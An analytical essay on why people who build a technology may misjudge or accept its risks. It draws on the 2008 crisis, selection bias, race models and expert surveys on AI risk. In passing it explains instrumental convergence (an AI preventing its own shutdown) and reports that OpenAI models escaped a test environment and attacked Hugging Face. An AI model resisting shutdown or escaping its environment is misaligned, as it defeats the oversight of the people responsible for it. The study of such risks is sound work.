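Before 2008, banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold investors claims on the borrowers' payments, divided into junior and senior slices. When borrowers stopped paying, investors in the senior slices lost money only after the junior slices were worth nothing. Banks could therefore turn a pool of risky loans into securities that looked almost perfectly safe, which made the technique very valuable to them.

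The safety of a senior slice depends on whether borrowers default separately or together. Suppose a pool contains 100 equal mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and a default wipes out the whole loan. Senior investors lose money only if more than 20 borrowers default. If each default is independent of the others, we should expect about five defaults, and the chance of more than 20 is about 1 in 50 million.

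Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a slump in house prices. In a slump, each borrower has a 32% chance of defaulting. Otherwise, it is 2%. The overall chance that any one borrower defaults is still 5%:

0.1 × 0.32 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.05

But in a slump about 32 borrowers default, and senior investors almost certainly lose money. Their overall chance of a loss is now about 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 50 million. An analyst who checked the loans one at a time would notice no difference, because each loan is as risky as before.

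Real rating models allowed for some tendency of mortgages to default together, but not enough. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) says one of the main causes of the disaster was overreliance on models that failed to account for defaults linked across the whole economy, though it describes its evidence as anecdotal. Banks added to the problem by pooling slices of many mortgage securities into new securities, called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), and slicing those in turn. CDOs depended even more on the assumption that defaults were largely independent, since a national slump would hit all the original pools at once.

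The rating agency Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis.

Many of the people who valued these products did not know what the products depended on. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that senior managers at AIG, an insurer, did not know the terms and risks of its $79 billion exposure to mortgage securities through derivatives. Top managers at the bank Merrill Lynch were surprised to learn that it held $55 billion of supposedly super-safe mortgage securities, which later lost billions. In 2006, Moody's gave its highest rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of them.

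Specialists at the rating agencies were in a better position to understand the assumption, because they had to choose a number for it. A central question, according to Griffin and Tang, is whether these specialists knowingly inflated their ratings or gave their honest judgement. *Credit Rating Crisis* has some evidence on both sides. Securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, as we would expect if banks shopped around for the most lenient agency. But more than 80% of the securities had ratings from two or three agencies, so shopping around can't explain most of the failures.

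Some people inside the industry saw that the loans themselves were dangerous. The Commission reports that by September 2004, executives at Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, recognised that many of its loans could have "catastrophic consequences", but the company kept making them. In 2005, Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned a meeting of central bankers that bankers' pay rewarded them for taking hidden risks. Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary who also understood finance well, dismissed the warning as misguided.

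The Commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable and blamed the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, for failing to stop the flow of bad mortgages. The Commission's six Democrats endorsed the report, but three Republicans wrote a joint dissent and a fourth wrote his own, according to HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable*.

### Why disasters are a misleading sample

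The shuttle and the 2008 crisis are well-known cases because they went badly. If the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 26% chance that all 135 flights would return safely. If they had, hardly anyone would now cite the managers' estimate as folly, although it would have been just as wrong. Good judgement can also go unrecorded, because an engineer who redesigns a seal before it fails prevents the accident that would have led to a public inquiry.

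Studying only disasters can greatly exaggerate how often owners miss a technology's risks. Imagine 100 dangerous technologies whose owners understood the risk in 80 cases and missed it in 20. Suppose disaster followed in two of the 80 and ten of the 20. A historian of disasters would study 12 cases and find that owners had missed the risk in ten of them, or 83%, compared with 20% of all 100 cases. Selecting reassuring cases instead could make owners look wiser than they were.

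Benjamin and colleagues looked at programmes with a history of serious accidents or near misses, including nuclear power. Reactors around the world had three core meltdowns in about 15,000 years of combined operation, four times the rate that the Reactor Safety Study of the 1970s had predicted for American reactors. If that prediction had been right for all reactors, the chance of three or more meltdowns would have been only about 4%, so this is fairly good evidence that the study was too optimistic. But a search among programmes that have had accidents will tend to find estimates of risk that were too low.

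Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Anyone who reads NASA's files after *Challenger* will notice the worries about O-rings, but before the accident managers also had to consider cracked turbine blades, unreliable temperature sensors and faulty steering jets, all of which Feynman describes. Jones argues that the official reports on both shuttle accidents made the causes seem too obvious. To judge whether managers should have listened to a warning, we also need to know how many similar warnings came to nothing.

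### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) consists mostly of cases, such as lead in petrol and mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, where authorities were slow to act on good evidence. Critics of precaution object that regulators also act on dangers that turn out not to exist. Hansen and Tickner's chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examines 88 supposed examples of this, taken largely from books by such critics.

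| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

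The other three false alarms concerned food irradiation, a crop disease called Southern corn leaf blight, and swine flu in 1976, when the US government vaccinated about 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. Critics were looking for false alarms, so their lists should have been full of them. But at least 28 of the 88 risks seem to have been real, which is a good reason to distrust those lists.

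However, a warning counts as a false alarm only if a regulator acted on it and later evidence gives at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism doesn't count because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. This definition suits a study of excessive regulation better than an estimate of how often warnings are wrong. If all 11 alarms that regulators ignored were false, the tally would be 28 real risks to 15 false alarms, instead of 28 to 4.

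Some of the 28 are also open to dispute. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier journal version of the study for labelling very uncertain risks "real", for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but stand by their main finding that genuine false alarms are rare.

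The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, complained on Cambridge Network that the European Environment Agency was "an organisation with a mission". The complaint is partly fair, since the agency's report openly argues for more precaution and its editors chose the cases with the help of advisers. The Alliance has its own agenda, though, and it wrongly says that the study lists the MMR vaccine as unsettled. In any case, the agency can't support its claim that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers, because it hasn't counted both in the same set of cases.

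The sociologist Allan Mazur came closer to this. He took 31 public controversies about technology and health between 1948 and 1971 from a list another researcher published in 1977, and used decades of later evidence to judge whether the warnings were right. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, reports that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. Warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from government officials or campaign groups. The amount of news coverage was unrelated to whether a warning was right.

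Mazur could not choose cases to suit his conclusion, which makes his result more trustworthy than the agency's. But the list contains only dangers that somebody had warned about in public, so it can't show how many went unnoticed. With only 31 cases, the true share of valid warnings could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%.

### A fairer test

To test fairly whether people who see a technology's power also see its risks, researchers could start with a list made before anyone knew how the technologies would turn out, and choose cases from it at random. A similar method has worked in the study of regulation, where researchers comparing Europe with the United States listed almost 3,000 risks and picked 100 at random.

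For each technology, the researchers would need dated documents, such as minutes and private letters, that show what particular people believed at the time. Memoirs and testimony to an inquiry are much weaker evidence, because the people giving them already know what happened. The sample should include both people who valued the technology highly and people who thought little of it. If both groups missed the same danger equally often, valuing the technology highly was not the reason people missed it.

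The researchers would also have to score risk from use and risk from failure separately. Otherwise, a general who worried constantly about enemy missiles but never about an accident in his own silo would get credit for understanding the risks of missiles. The scorers should not know how each technology turned out, although this would be hard to arrange for anything as famous as the shuttle.

Researchers studying AI don't have to rely on archives. They could ask officials and company leaders now, in confidence, how powerful they expect AI to become and how likely they think misuse and loss of control are. This would give researchers dated answers, recorded before anyone knows which are right.

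## Why those who proceed may see less risk, or see it and proceed

The people in charge of a technology would be an unusual group to survey, because many who thought it a bad idea will have stayed away or left. They may therefore see less risk than others who understand the technology equally well, or they may see just as much and proceed because they expect a rival to. In either case, the last step of the hopeful argument can fail, because sound estimates of the risk can exist without leading to adequate measures.

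### The most optimistic group decides

Suppose ten groups could each release a new technology without anyone else's permission. Its true net value to the world is −1, so nobody should release it, but nobody knows this. Each group estimates the value with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1, and releases the technology if its estimate is above zero.

A group makes this mistake only if its error is more than one standard deviation too high, which has a probability of about 16%. The chance that all ten groups avoid it is 0.841^10, or about 18%, so the chance that at least one of them releases the technology is about 82%.

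Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Every group means well, and the estimates are right on average, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate. The groups that go ahead will on average have put the value at about +0.5, and they can be sincere. In one of the paper's examples, many people could have introduced rabbits to Australia, and it took only one person who wanted to. Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported a dozen or two in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm.

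The chance of a mistaken release depends on how many groups can act. It is about 40% with three groups and 82% with ten. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, though far fewer can afford to train the most advanced systems. AI companies also stand to gain privately, which makes a release more likely. If each of the ten groups expected a private gain worth 0.5 and acted on any estimate above −0.5, the chance would rise from 82% to more than 97%.

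These figures assume that the groups don't talk to each other. If all ten shared their estimates and acted on the average, the chance of a mistake would fall to about 1 in 1,300. This is a good argument for letting outsiders see the evidence. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that well-informed people often still disagree, and that sharing information can itself be the dangerous act.

The groups' errors may also be related, since AI developers read the same papers and hire from the same universities. If half the variance in each group's error came from a shared source, the chance that at least one would release the technology would fall from 82% to about 54%. But pooling would then help much less, because averaging can't remove an error they all share. The average of the ten estimates would be wrong about 9% of the time.

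Other people can sometimes stop a group that wants to go ahead. A regulator might do this well, but giving every group a veto creates the reverse problem, because a single group can then block a worthwhile project. If the true value of a project were +1 and any of ten groups could block it, there would be an 82% chance that at least one of them did. The United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can block a resolution, has some of this problem.

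A group can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by asking what the project is worth if everybody else has decided against it. But a group that thinks the others are fools won't do this. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the history of lone action is not clearly bad. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, when most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. A blog post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes that concession. Bostrom and colleagues caution that people may remember the successes of lone action better than its failures. A good average record is also little reassurance when a mistake can't be undone.

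### Who enters a field

In the example, all ten groups could already act, but in practice people decide whether to acquire that ability. Bostrom and colleagues note in passing that some people are unable to carry out a project only because they once judged it a bad idea and stopped preparing for it. A vote among those who could carry it out would exclude them.

This kind of selection changes how benefit and risk appear to be related. Suppose everyone rates a technology's benefit as 1, 2 or 3 and its risk as 1, 2 or 3, and all nine combinations are equally common. Across the whole population, knowing someone's rating of the benefit tells us nothing about their rating of the risk. Now suppose people enter the field only if they rate the benefit at least one point higher than the risk. Only three combinations qualify:

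| Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 |

On average, entrants rate the benefit at 2.67 and the risk at 1.33, while the people who stay out rate them at 1.67 and 2.33. The field is therefore full of people who think the technology is useful and fairly safe, although nobody has changed their mind or distorted any evidence.

Among the entrants, however, anyone who rates the risk at 2 must rate the benefit at 3. Entrants who see more risk therefore tend to see more benefit, with a correlation of 0.5. The rule for entering the field creates this correlation by excluding everyone who sees a high risk without a higher benefit.

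The same thing happens with ratings on a continuous scale. If B is judged benefit and R is judged risk, then for any group of people:

covariance of B and R = [variance of (B + R) − variance of (B − R)] ÷ 4

Suppose the benefit a person sees (B) and the risk they see (R) are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. In the whole population, B + R and B − R have equal variances, so the covariance of B and R is zero. Entry depends only on B − R, so excluding people with low values of B − R shrinks its variance but leaves the variance of B + R unchanged. The covariance of B and R among entrants is therefore positive. If the average person sees equal benefit and risk, and people enter whenever they see more benefit than risk, the correlation among entrants is about 0.47.

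This can hide the affect heuristic. If the heuristic produces a correlation of −0.5 between judged benefit and judged risk in the general population, the same selection would leave a correlation of about −0.04 among entrants. A researcher who surveyed only people in the field might wrongly conclude that their feelings about the technology didn't affect how they judged its risk.

Some people take jobs for the salary or because a friend works there, which weakens this selection, and others enter a field because its dangers worry them. Selection also continues after people join, because when those who have grown worried leave, the remaining staff are more confident on average. The physicist Joseph Rotblat helped start Britain's atomic bomb project because he feared a German bomb, but he later left the Manhattan Project. He had come to think he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated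 the likelihood that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

### Cutting safety to win

Even people who agree exactly on the risk may go ahead if they fear losing a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

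A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 minus the *enmity* between the teams, so with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the model has two teams with an enmity of 1, each team knows the other's capability, and the stronger team leads by 0.3. The weaker team considers losing as bad as a disaster, so it would give up nearly all its safety if that would let it win. To stay ahead of a rival with no safety, the leader can have a safety level of at most 0.3. It therefore wins the race with a 70% chance of disaster, which it knows about and accepts.

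The table shows the overall chance of disaster, worked out from the model's formulas for a maximum capability of 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

The teams in this model correctly judge how likely disaster is and how bad it would be, so they satisfy every premise of the hopeful argument except the last. Enmity is closely related to strategic value, because both depend on how much worse it is to come second. A government that becomes more convinced that AI will decide which country leads is therefore like a team whose enmity has risen, and in the model such a team takes fewer precautions.

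The most surprising result is in the bottom row, where, with two teams and an enmity of 1, the risk is highest when the teams know the most about each other. A team that knows it has a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead, but if it knows only that its own capability is high, it can be careful.

### When knowing about rivals helps

That result depends partly on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. In its model of two states, a state's chance of winning depends on how far ahead it is and on how *decisive* the race is, meaning how much a small lead matters. A state that leads by 0.5 wins about 62% of the time when decisiveness is 1, and more than 99% of the time when it is 10. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which any lead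 guarantees victory.

When luck matters more, states gain less by cutting safety, and public knowledge of capabilities becomes safer than private knowledge. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' example, with an enmity of 0.9, this change happens at a decisiveness of about 6. Public knowledge can help because a state that learns it is far behind may stop trying to catch up. But as in the earlier findings, states are never worse off knowing nobody's capability than knowing only their own.

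The missile race of the 1950s shows how secrecy can speed up an arms race. Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles without proving their claims, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest that states cut more corners when they expect fast, certain progress, because the race then looks decisive. An official who is very impressed by AI may well expect such progress. If the official is wrong, their country takes a risk for very little gain.

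In both models, each side chooses its safety level once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms speed up or slow down at any time, so each can respond to the other. The firms can then agree to go slowly and threaten to race if either breaks the agreement. The threat works only if they can see each other's progress, and a long delay before a firm's internal models become visible makes cheating more attractive. Information about rivals is therefore useful when it lets firms enforce an agreement, although it is dangerous when it only shows a team how little safety it can keep and still win.

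### Whether a worse catastrophe would stop the race

All this information concerns rivals' capabilities, whereas the hopeful argument is about information on the danger itself. Models differ on whether a greater danger deters racing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can each either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. They find that each has a selfish reason to pause if the states think losing control would be bad enough. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that a worse catastrophe does not deter rivals at all once a race is under way, because everyone suffers it whoever causes it.

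A simplified version of the choice shows where they differ. A selfish state should race if:

gain from racing > (chance of catastrophe if it races − chance if it pauses) × cost of catastrophe

If a rival will build an equally dangerous AI anyway, pausing would not reduce the expected harm, however terrible the catastrophe. That is essentially Tan's case. But if a pause would lower the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 10%, the state should pause when the harm would be more than 20 times what it could gain by racing. A leader who understands how severe the catastrophe would be may therefore still race if they think pausing would barely lower its chance.

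Restraint by a single developer probably helps, but less than its supporters would like. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies and finds that when one slows down, the others slow down too, but not as much. In the model, if all three race, they take 18 months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on how much computing power they put into research would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. The 75% is an assumption, and the model's other inputs are no firmer. Still, the gap between 75% and 4% illustrates how three well-informed companies could accept a risk they would reject if they could decide together.

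Fudenberg and Koh's result supports the hopeful argument more. In their model, racing is the only stable outcome when the risk of disaster is low. At intermediate levels, firms may either race or hold back together, and when the risk is high enough, racing is no longer stable. Better knowledge of the danger could therefore help a great deal if it moved firms' estimates across one of these boundaries, but firms whose estimates rose and stayed in the low range would go on racing.

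These models assume people respond to risk in a calculating way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this with 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, a player could develop AI safely and advance one step, or unsafely and advance 1.5 steps for a higher immediate payoff. Players who won or tied could then suffer a setback. The probability of a setback rose with how often they had chosen the unsafe option, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on their group.

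The researchers expected players to be more cautious when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. In unplanned analyses, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind.

The players knew the risk, so ignorance doesn't explain their choices. But a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a loss of control over AI could hurt everyone. People might be more careful with other people's lives than with their own winnings in a game, or they might expect someone else to worry about the risk.

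### When a belief pays

People can also talk themselves into believing that a risk is small because their income or rank depends on it. This motivated reasoning would undermine the fourth premise, that their estimate of the risk is sound, whereas rivalry undermines only the fifth.

Motivated reasoning is hard to tell apart from selection. Industry toxicologists' milder view of chemicals, for example, could come from either. If selection explains it, their opinions should already have differed from their peers' when they were students, whereas motivated reasoning should change their opinions after they join a company, and perhaps change them back after they leave. A survey taken at one time can't show which happened.

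The space shuttle is better evidence of motivated reasoning, because NASA set aside its boosters' record of failures and adopted a far lower estimate of the risk, which suited the organisation. Selection can't easily explain why an organisation would discard a number it already had. But if managers quoted the new figure without believing it, they were being dishonest instead.

Motivated reasoning explains the behaviour of executives at the mortgage lender Countrywide less well, because they recognised the danger of its loans but the company kept making them. People whose pay depends on taking a risk don't need to deceive themselves about it if somebody else will bear most of the loss.

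Researchers could test for motivated reasoning by giving people the same safety evidence about an AI system and randomly choosing half of them to earn a bonus if the system is released. Everyone would also be paid for an accurate private estimate of the chance of failure. If the bonus group still gave lower estimates, selection and rivalry could not explain the difference, and they would have little to gain by lying.

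People who rationally take risks because of a rival should become more cautious when the rival drops out. Albert Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to support atomic research, later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he no longer thought the German threat justified the work. But as Emery-Xu and colleagues note, the project went on taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Fear of a German bomb can't explain those later risks, although some officials were by then thinking about Japan and the Soviet Union. AI company leaders who warn about the technology while building it often say that a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. That explanation could be tested in the same way, by seeing whether they became more cautious if the rival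 stopped.

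## What AI researchers' expectations of AI say about their view of its risks

If people who understand AI's power also tend to understand its risks, those who expect the most from AI should also see the most danger in it. In several surveys, the same AI experts, company staff or members of the public answered questions about how much they expect AI to do and how dangerous they think it is, but few of these surveys included a separate question about loss of control.

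### Expecting more from AI

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They surveyed 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, and 1,100 members of the German public. Each person read 15 statements about AI in ten years' time, drawn at random from a list of 71 that included "AI is humorous" and "AI destroys humanity", and rated how likely each development was, how risky it would be for them personally and how useful it would be. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

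On average, the experts thought the developments more likely than the public did (25 against 13) and more useful (15 against −5), but less risky (19 against 35). The group that expected more from AI therefore saw less risk in it, but the same may not be true of individuals within each group. To compare individuals, Brauner and colleagues averaged each person's ratings and correlated these averages within each group.

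| Ratings compared | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and benefit | −0.30 | −0.64 |
| Likelihood and benefit | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Likelihood and risk | 0.14 | 0.21 |

People who saw more benefit in AI saw less risk, as the affect heuristic predicts, but those who thought the developments were more likely saw, if anything, slightly more risk. Using judged benefit as a stand-in for judged power would therefore have given the wrong direction for the relationship between judged power and judged risk.

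The correlation of 0.14 among experts is not statistically significant. With only 119 people, the true correlation could plausibly be from −0.04 to 0.32, so there may be no relationship, or one stronger than the public's.

The table also suggests why the link between likelihood and risk is so weak among experts. Those who expected more from AI also tended to see more benefit in it, and seeing more benefit went with seeing less risk. This could hide a tendency for high expectations to go with worry. A *partial correlation* estimates how two ratings would be related among people who gave the same answer on a third. For likelihood and risk among experts who see equal benefit, it is:

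(0.14 − 0.40 × −0.30) ÷ √[(1 − 0.40²) × (1 − 0.30²)] ≈ 0.30

The same calculation gives about 0.40 for the public. Among experts who think AI equally useful, those who expect more of these developments tend to see more risk. This modestly supports the hopeful argument, but some of the link may come from people who choose high numbers on every scale.

The likelihood ratings are also a crude measure of belief in AI's power, because the 71 statements cover such different things. An expert who expects AI to explain its decisions and improve our health can have the same average rating as one who expects it to divide society and determine warfare. The first would be less worried than the second, so averaging across all the statements weakens any correlation with perceived risk. A better test would use only statements about what AI will be able to do.

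Judged risk and benefit were less closely related among experts, perhaps partly because people who see high risk and little benefit in AI are unlikely to make a career of it. Experts may also be better at judging the two separately. Risk also mattered less to experts' overall opinion of AI. Among people who saw equal benefit, a given increase in judged risk went with a fall in overall opinion about half as large for experts as for the public.

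Feeling competent with AI seems more closely related to liking it than to expecting a lot from it. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) found that people in the same German sample who felt readier to understand and use AI saw more benefit (0.27) and less risk (−0.18), but their expectations were barely higher (0.09).

### Ahead of humans but under control

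The individual statements are more revealing than the averages, although only about 25 experts rated each one, so the experts' figures are rough.

| In ten years' time | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse AI | 90.5 | 67.7 | 77.8 | 68.4 |
| AI can optimise itself | 58.0 | 45.0 | 30.4 | 43.0 |
| AI surpasses human abilities | 25.0 | 29.5 | 9.7 | 43.3 |
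| Humans can no longer control AI | −24.2 | 18.1 | 43.9 | 57.2 |
| AI destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 | 30.7 | 42.3 |

The third row is close to a direct test of whether people infer risk from power. The experts and the public thought it about equally likely that AI would be more capable than humans, but the public saw far more risk in this. The experts also leaned towards thinking that humans would keep control of AI, while the public leaned towards thinking they would not. Many of the experts apparently expected AI to surpass humans and still do what humans want.

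The experts, however, thought criminal misuse was more likely and riskier than the public did. The nanotechnology scientists also differed from the public in both directions, worrying more about pollution but less about self-replicating robots. But the AI experts worried more about risk from use and less about loss of control.

The experts gave AI that destroys humanity a risk of 30.7 and AI that independently writes news a risk of 70.2. They probably rated extinction lower because they thought it very unlikely, since they can't have thought it would do less harm. If so, an expert could fully accept how severe a loss of control would be and still give it a low risk rating. The hopeful argument would then have failed at a later step, when the expert judged probability.

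Americans also seem to worry more about misuse than about AI acting on its own. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and their most common fears were job loss (64%) and becoming mentally dependent on AI (56%). The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports that far more respondents feared criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than AI running out of control (*Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识*, 2026).

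Specialists in AI risk disagree about which dangers matter most. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 of them chose, from a list of 24, the three risks that most concerned them for the years to 2030. Of these specialists, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 23.5% chose the centralisation of power, the second most common. Even the highest figure is only about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have received if everyone had chosen at random.

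### AI as a tool or an agent

Someone who thinks of AI as a tool can believe that it will surpass humans without expecting anyone to lose control of it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for this view among 111 AI experts, mostly academics. Field asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

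Field found two clusters of beliefs. In the "controllable tool" cluster, experts who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own tended to think that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. They also tended to want AGI sooner. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, experts who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

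The clusters are tendencies, and many experts held a mixture of these beliefs. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks were overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently think a danger is exaggerated and still want researchers to work on it.

One participant made a good case for the tool view, writing that intelligence and autonomy are separate and that current language models have no motivations or objectives of their own. If that is right, a model could become far more intelligent without becoming more likely to resist its owners. But the argument is weaker for systems that companies train to pursue long tasks. The OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face didn't need human-like motives to do harm that nobody had asked for.

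The main reply to the tool view is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AIs with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. Suppose a company tells an AI to keep its warehouses full. The AI can't do this if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody told it to value its own survival. If the idea is right, greater power makes a loss of control more likely as well as more severe, because a more capable AI has more ways to avoid being switched off.

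In Field's survey, about 63% of the experts had at most heard of instrumental convergence, while 21% knew it fairly well or better. All of them had at least some knowledge of machine learning algorithms. Most had learned how to build AI without learning one of the main arguments for how it might fail, much as chemists can make nanoparticles without knowing what the particles do to the lungs. But people can reach the same conclusion without knowing the term, and 51% of the experts agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AIs.

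Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the idea accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The gap was larger between experts who knew about *scalable oversight*, which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and those who didn't. Only 15% of those who knew this subject well or fairly well thought we could always turn off an AI, compared with 41% of the others.

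### The most worried group

Safety researchers were the most worried group in the survey, and they also had the highest expectations of AI. The table shows average agreement, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
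| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

This is what the hopeful argument predicts. It suggests that some academics and engineers were unworried because they doubted AI would become very powerful soon. If so, they might start to worry once they were convinced it would.

But the comparison rests on very few safety researchers. Field's percentages imply about ten, and the group's average answers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven answered these questions. Most of the safety researchers came through a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety that Field also attended, so they may have learned the same arguments from the same people. The belief that existing methods can produce AGI was also not among the most strongly correlated beliefs across the whole sample.

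People's choice of career could also create the pattern. Someone who thinks AGI is remote, or near but harmless, has little reason to become a safety researcher. If only people who think AGI is both near and dangerous choose the job, safety researchers will score high on both beliefs, even if expecting AGI soon never makes anyone more worried about it.

Self-selection is a problem for the whole survey, because only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much difference it can make. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 16.2% on average, with a median of 5%. Before an event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%. The question was slightly different and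 AI had advanced in the meantime, but people who choose to attend an event on AI catastrophe are probably more worried about it than most.

It is also hard to tell whether knowing about alignment makes experts worry or whether worried experts read about alignment. Field tried to find out by giving each participant a randomly chosen short text to read. One was by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who warns about alignment risk, and another came from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, the series that links recognising AI's power to recognising its danger. A news article that didn't mention AGI was the comparison. Participants became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the texts had similar effects.

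That is discouraging for anyone who hopes a single briefing will change an official's mind. But only 87 people, about 22 per text, reached the questions after the reading, which is enough to detect a large effect but not a modest one. A few minutes of reading also can't show what months of study would do.

### Slow and rapid progress

Researchers can also test whether people connect power with risk by asking the same person about two futures. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel that started with 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In May and June 2026, it asked the panel how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the people alive within five years.

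The experts gave separate answers for slow and rapid progress up to 2030. With slow progress, AI would be no more than a capable assistant. With rapid progress, it would match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
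|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

This is some of the best evidence for the hopeful argument. The typical expert thought a world with much more powerful AI would be about five times as dangerous in the long run. Differences between optimists and pessimists can't explain this, because the same people judged both futures. In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

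Suppose an official accepts these figures and thinks progress will be either slow or rapid. If the official gives rapid progress a 20% chance, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If briefings on AI's power persuade the official to give rapid progress an 80% chance instead, the estimate more than doubles, to 8.4%. But an official who thinks a powerful AI is just as safe as a weak one would have no reason to change the estimate.

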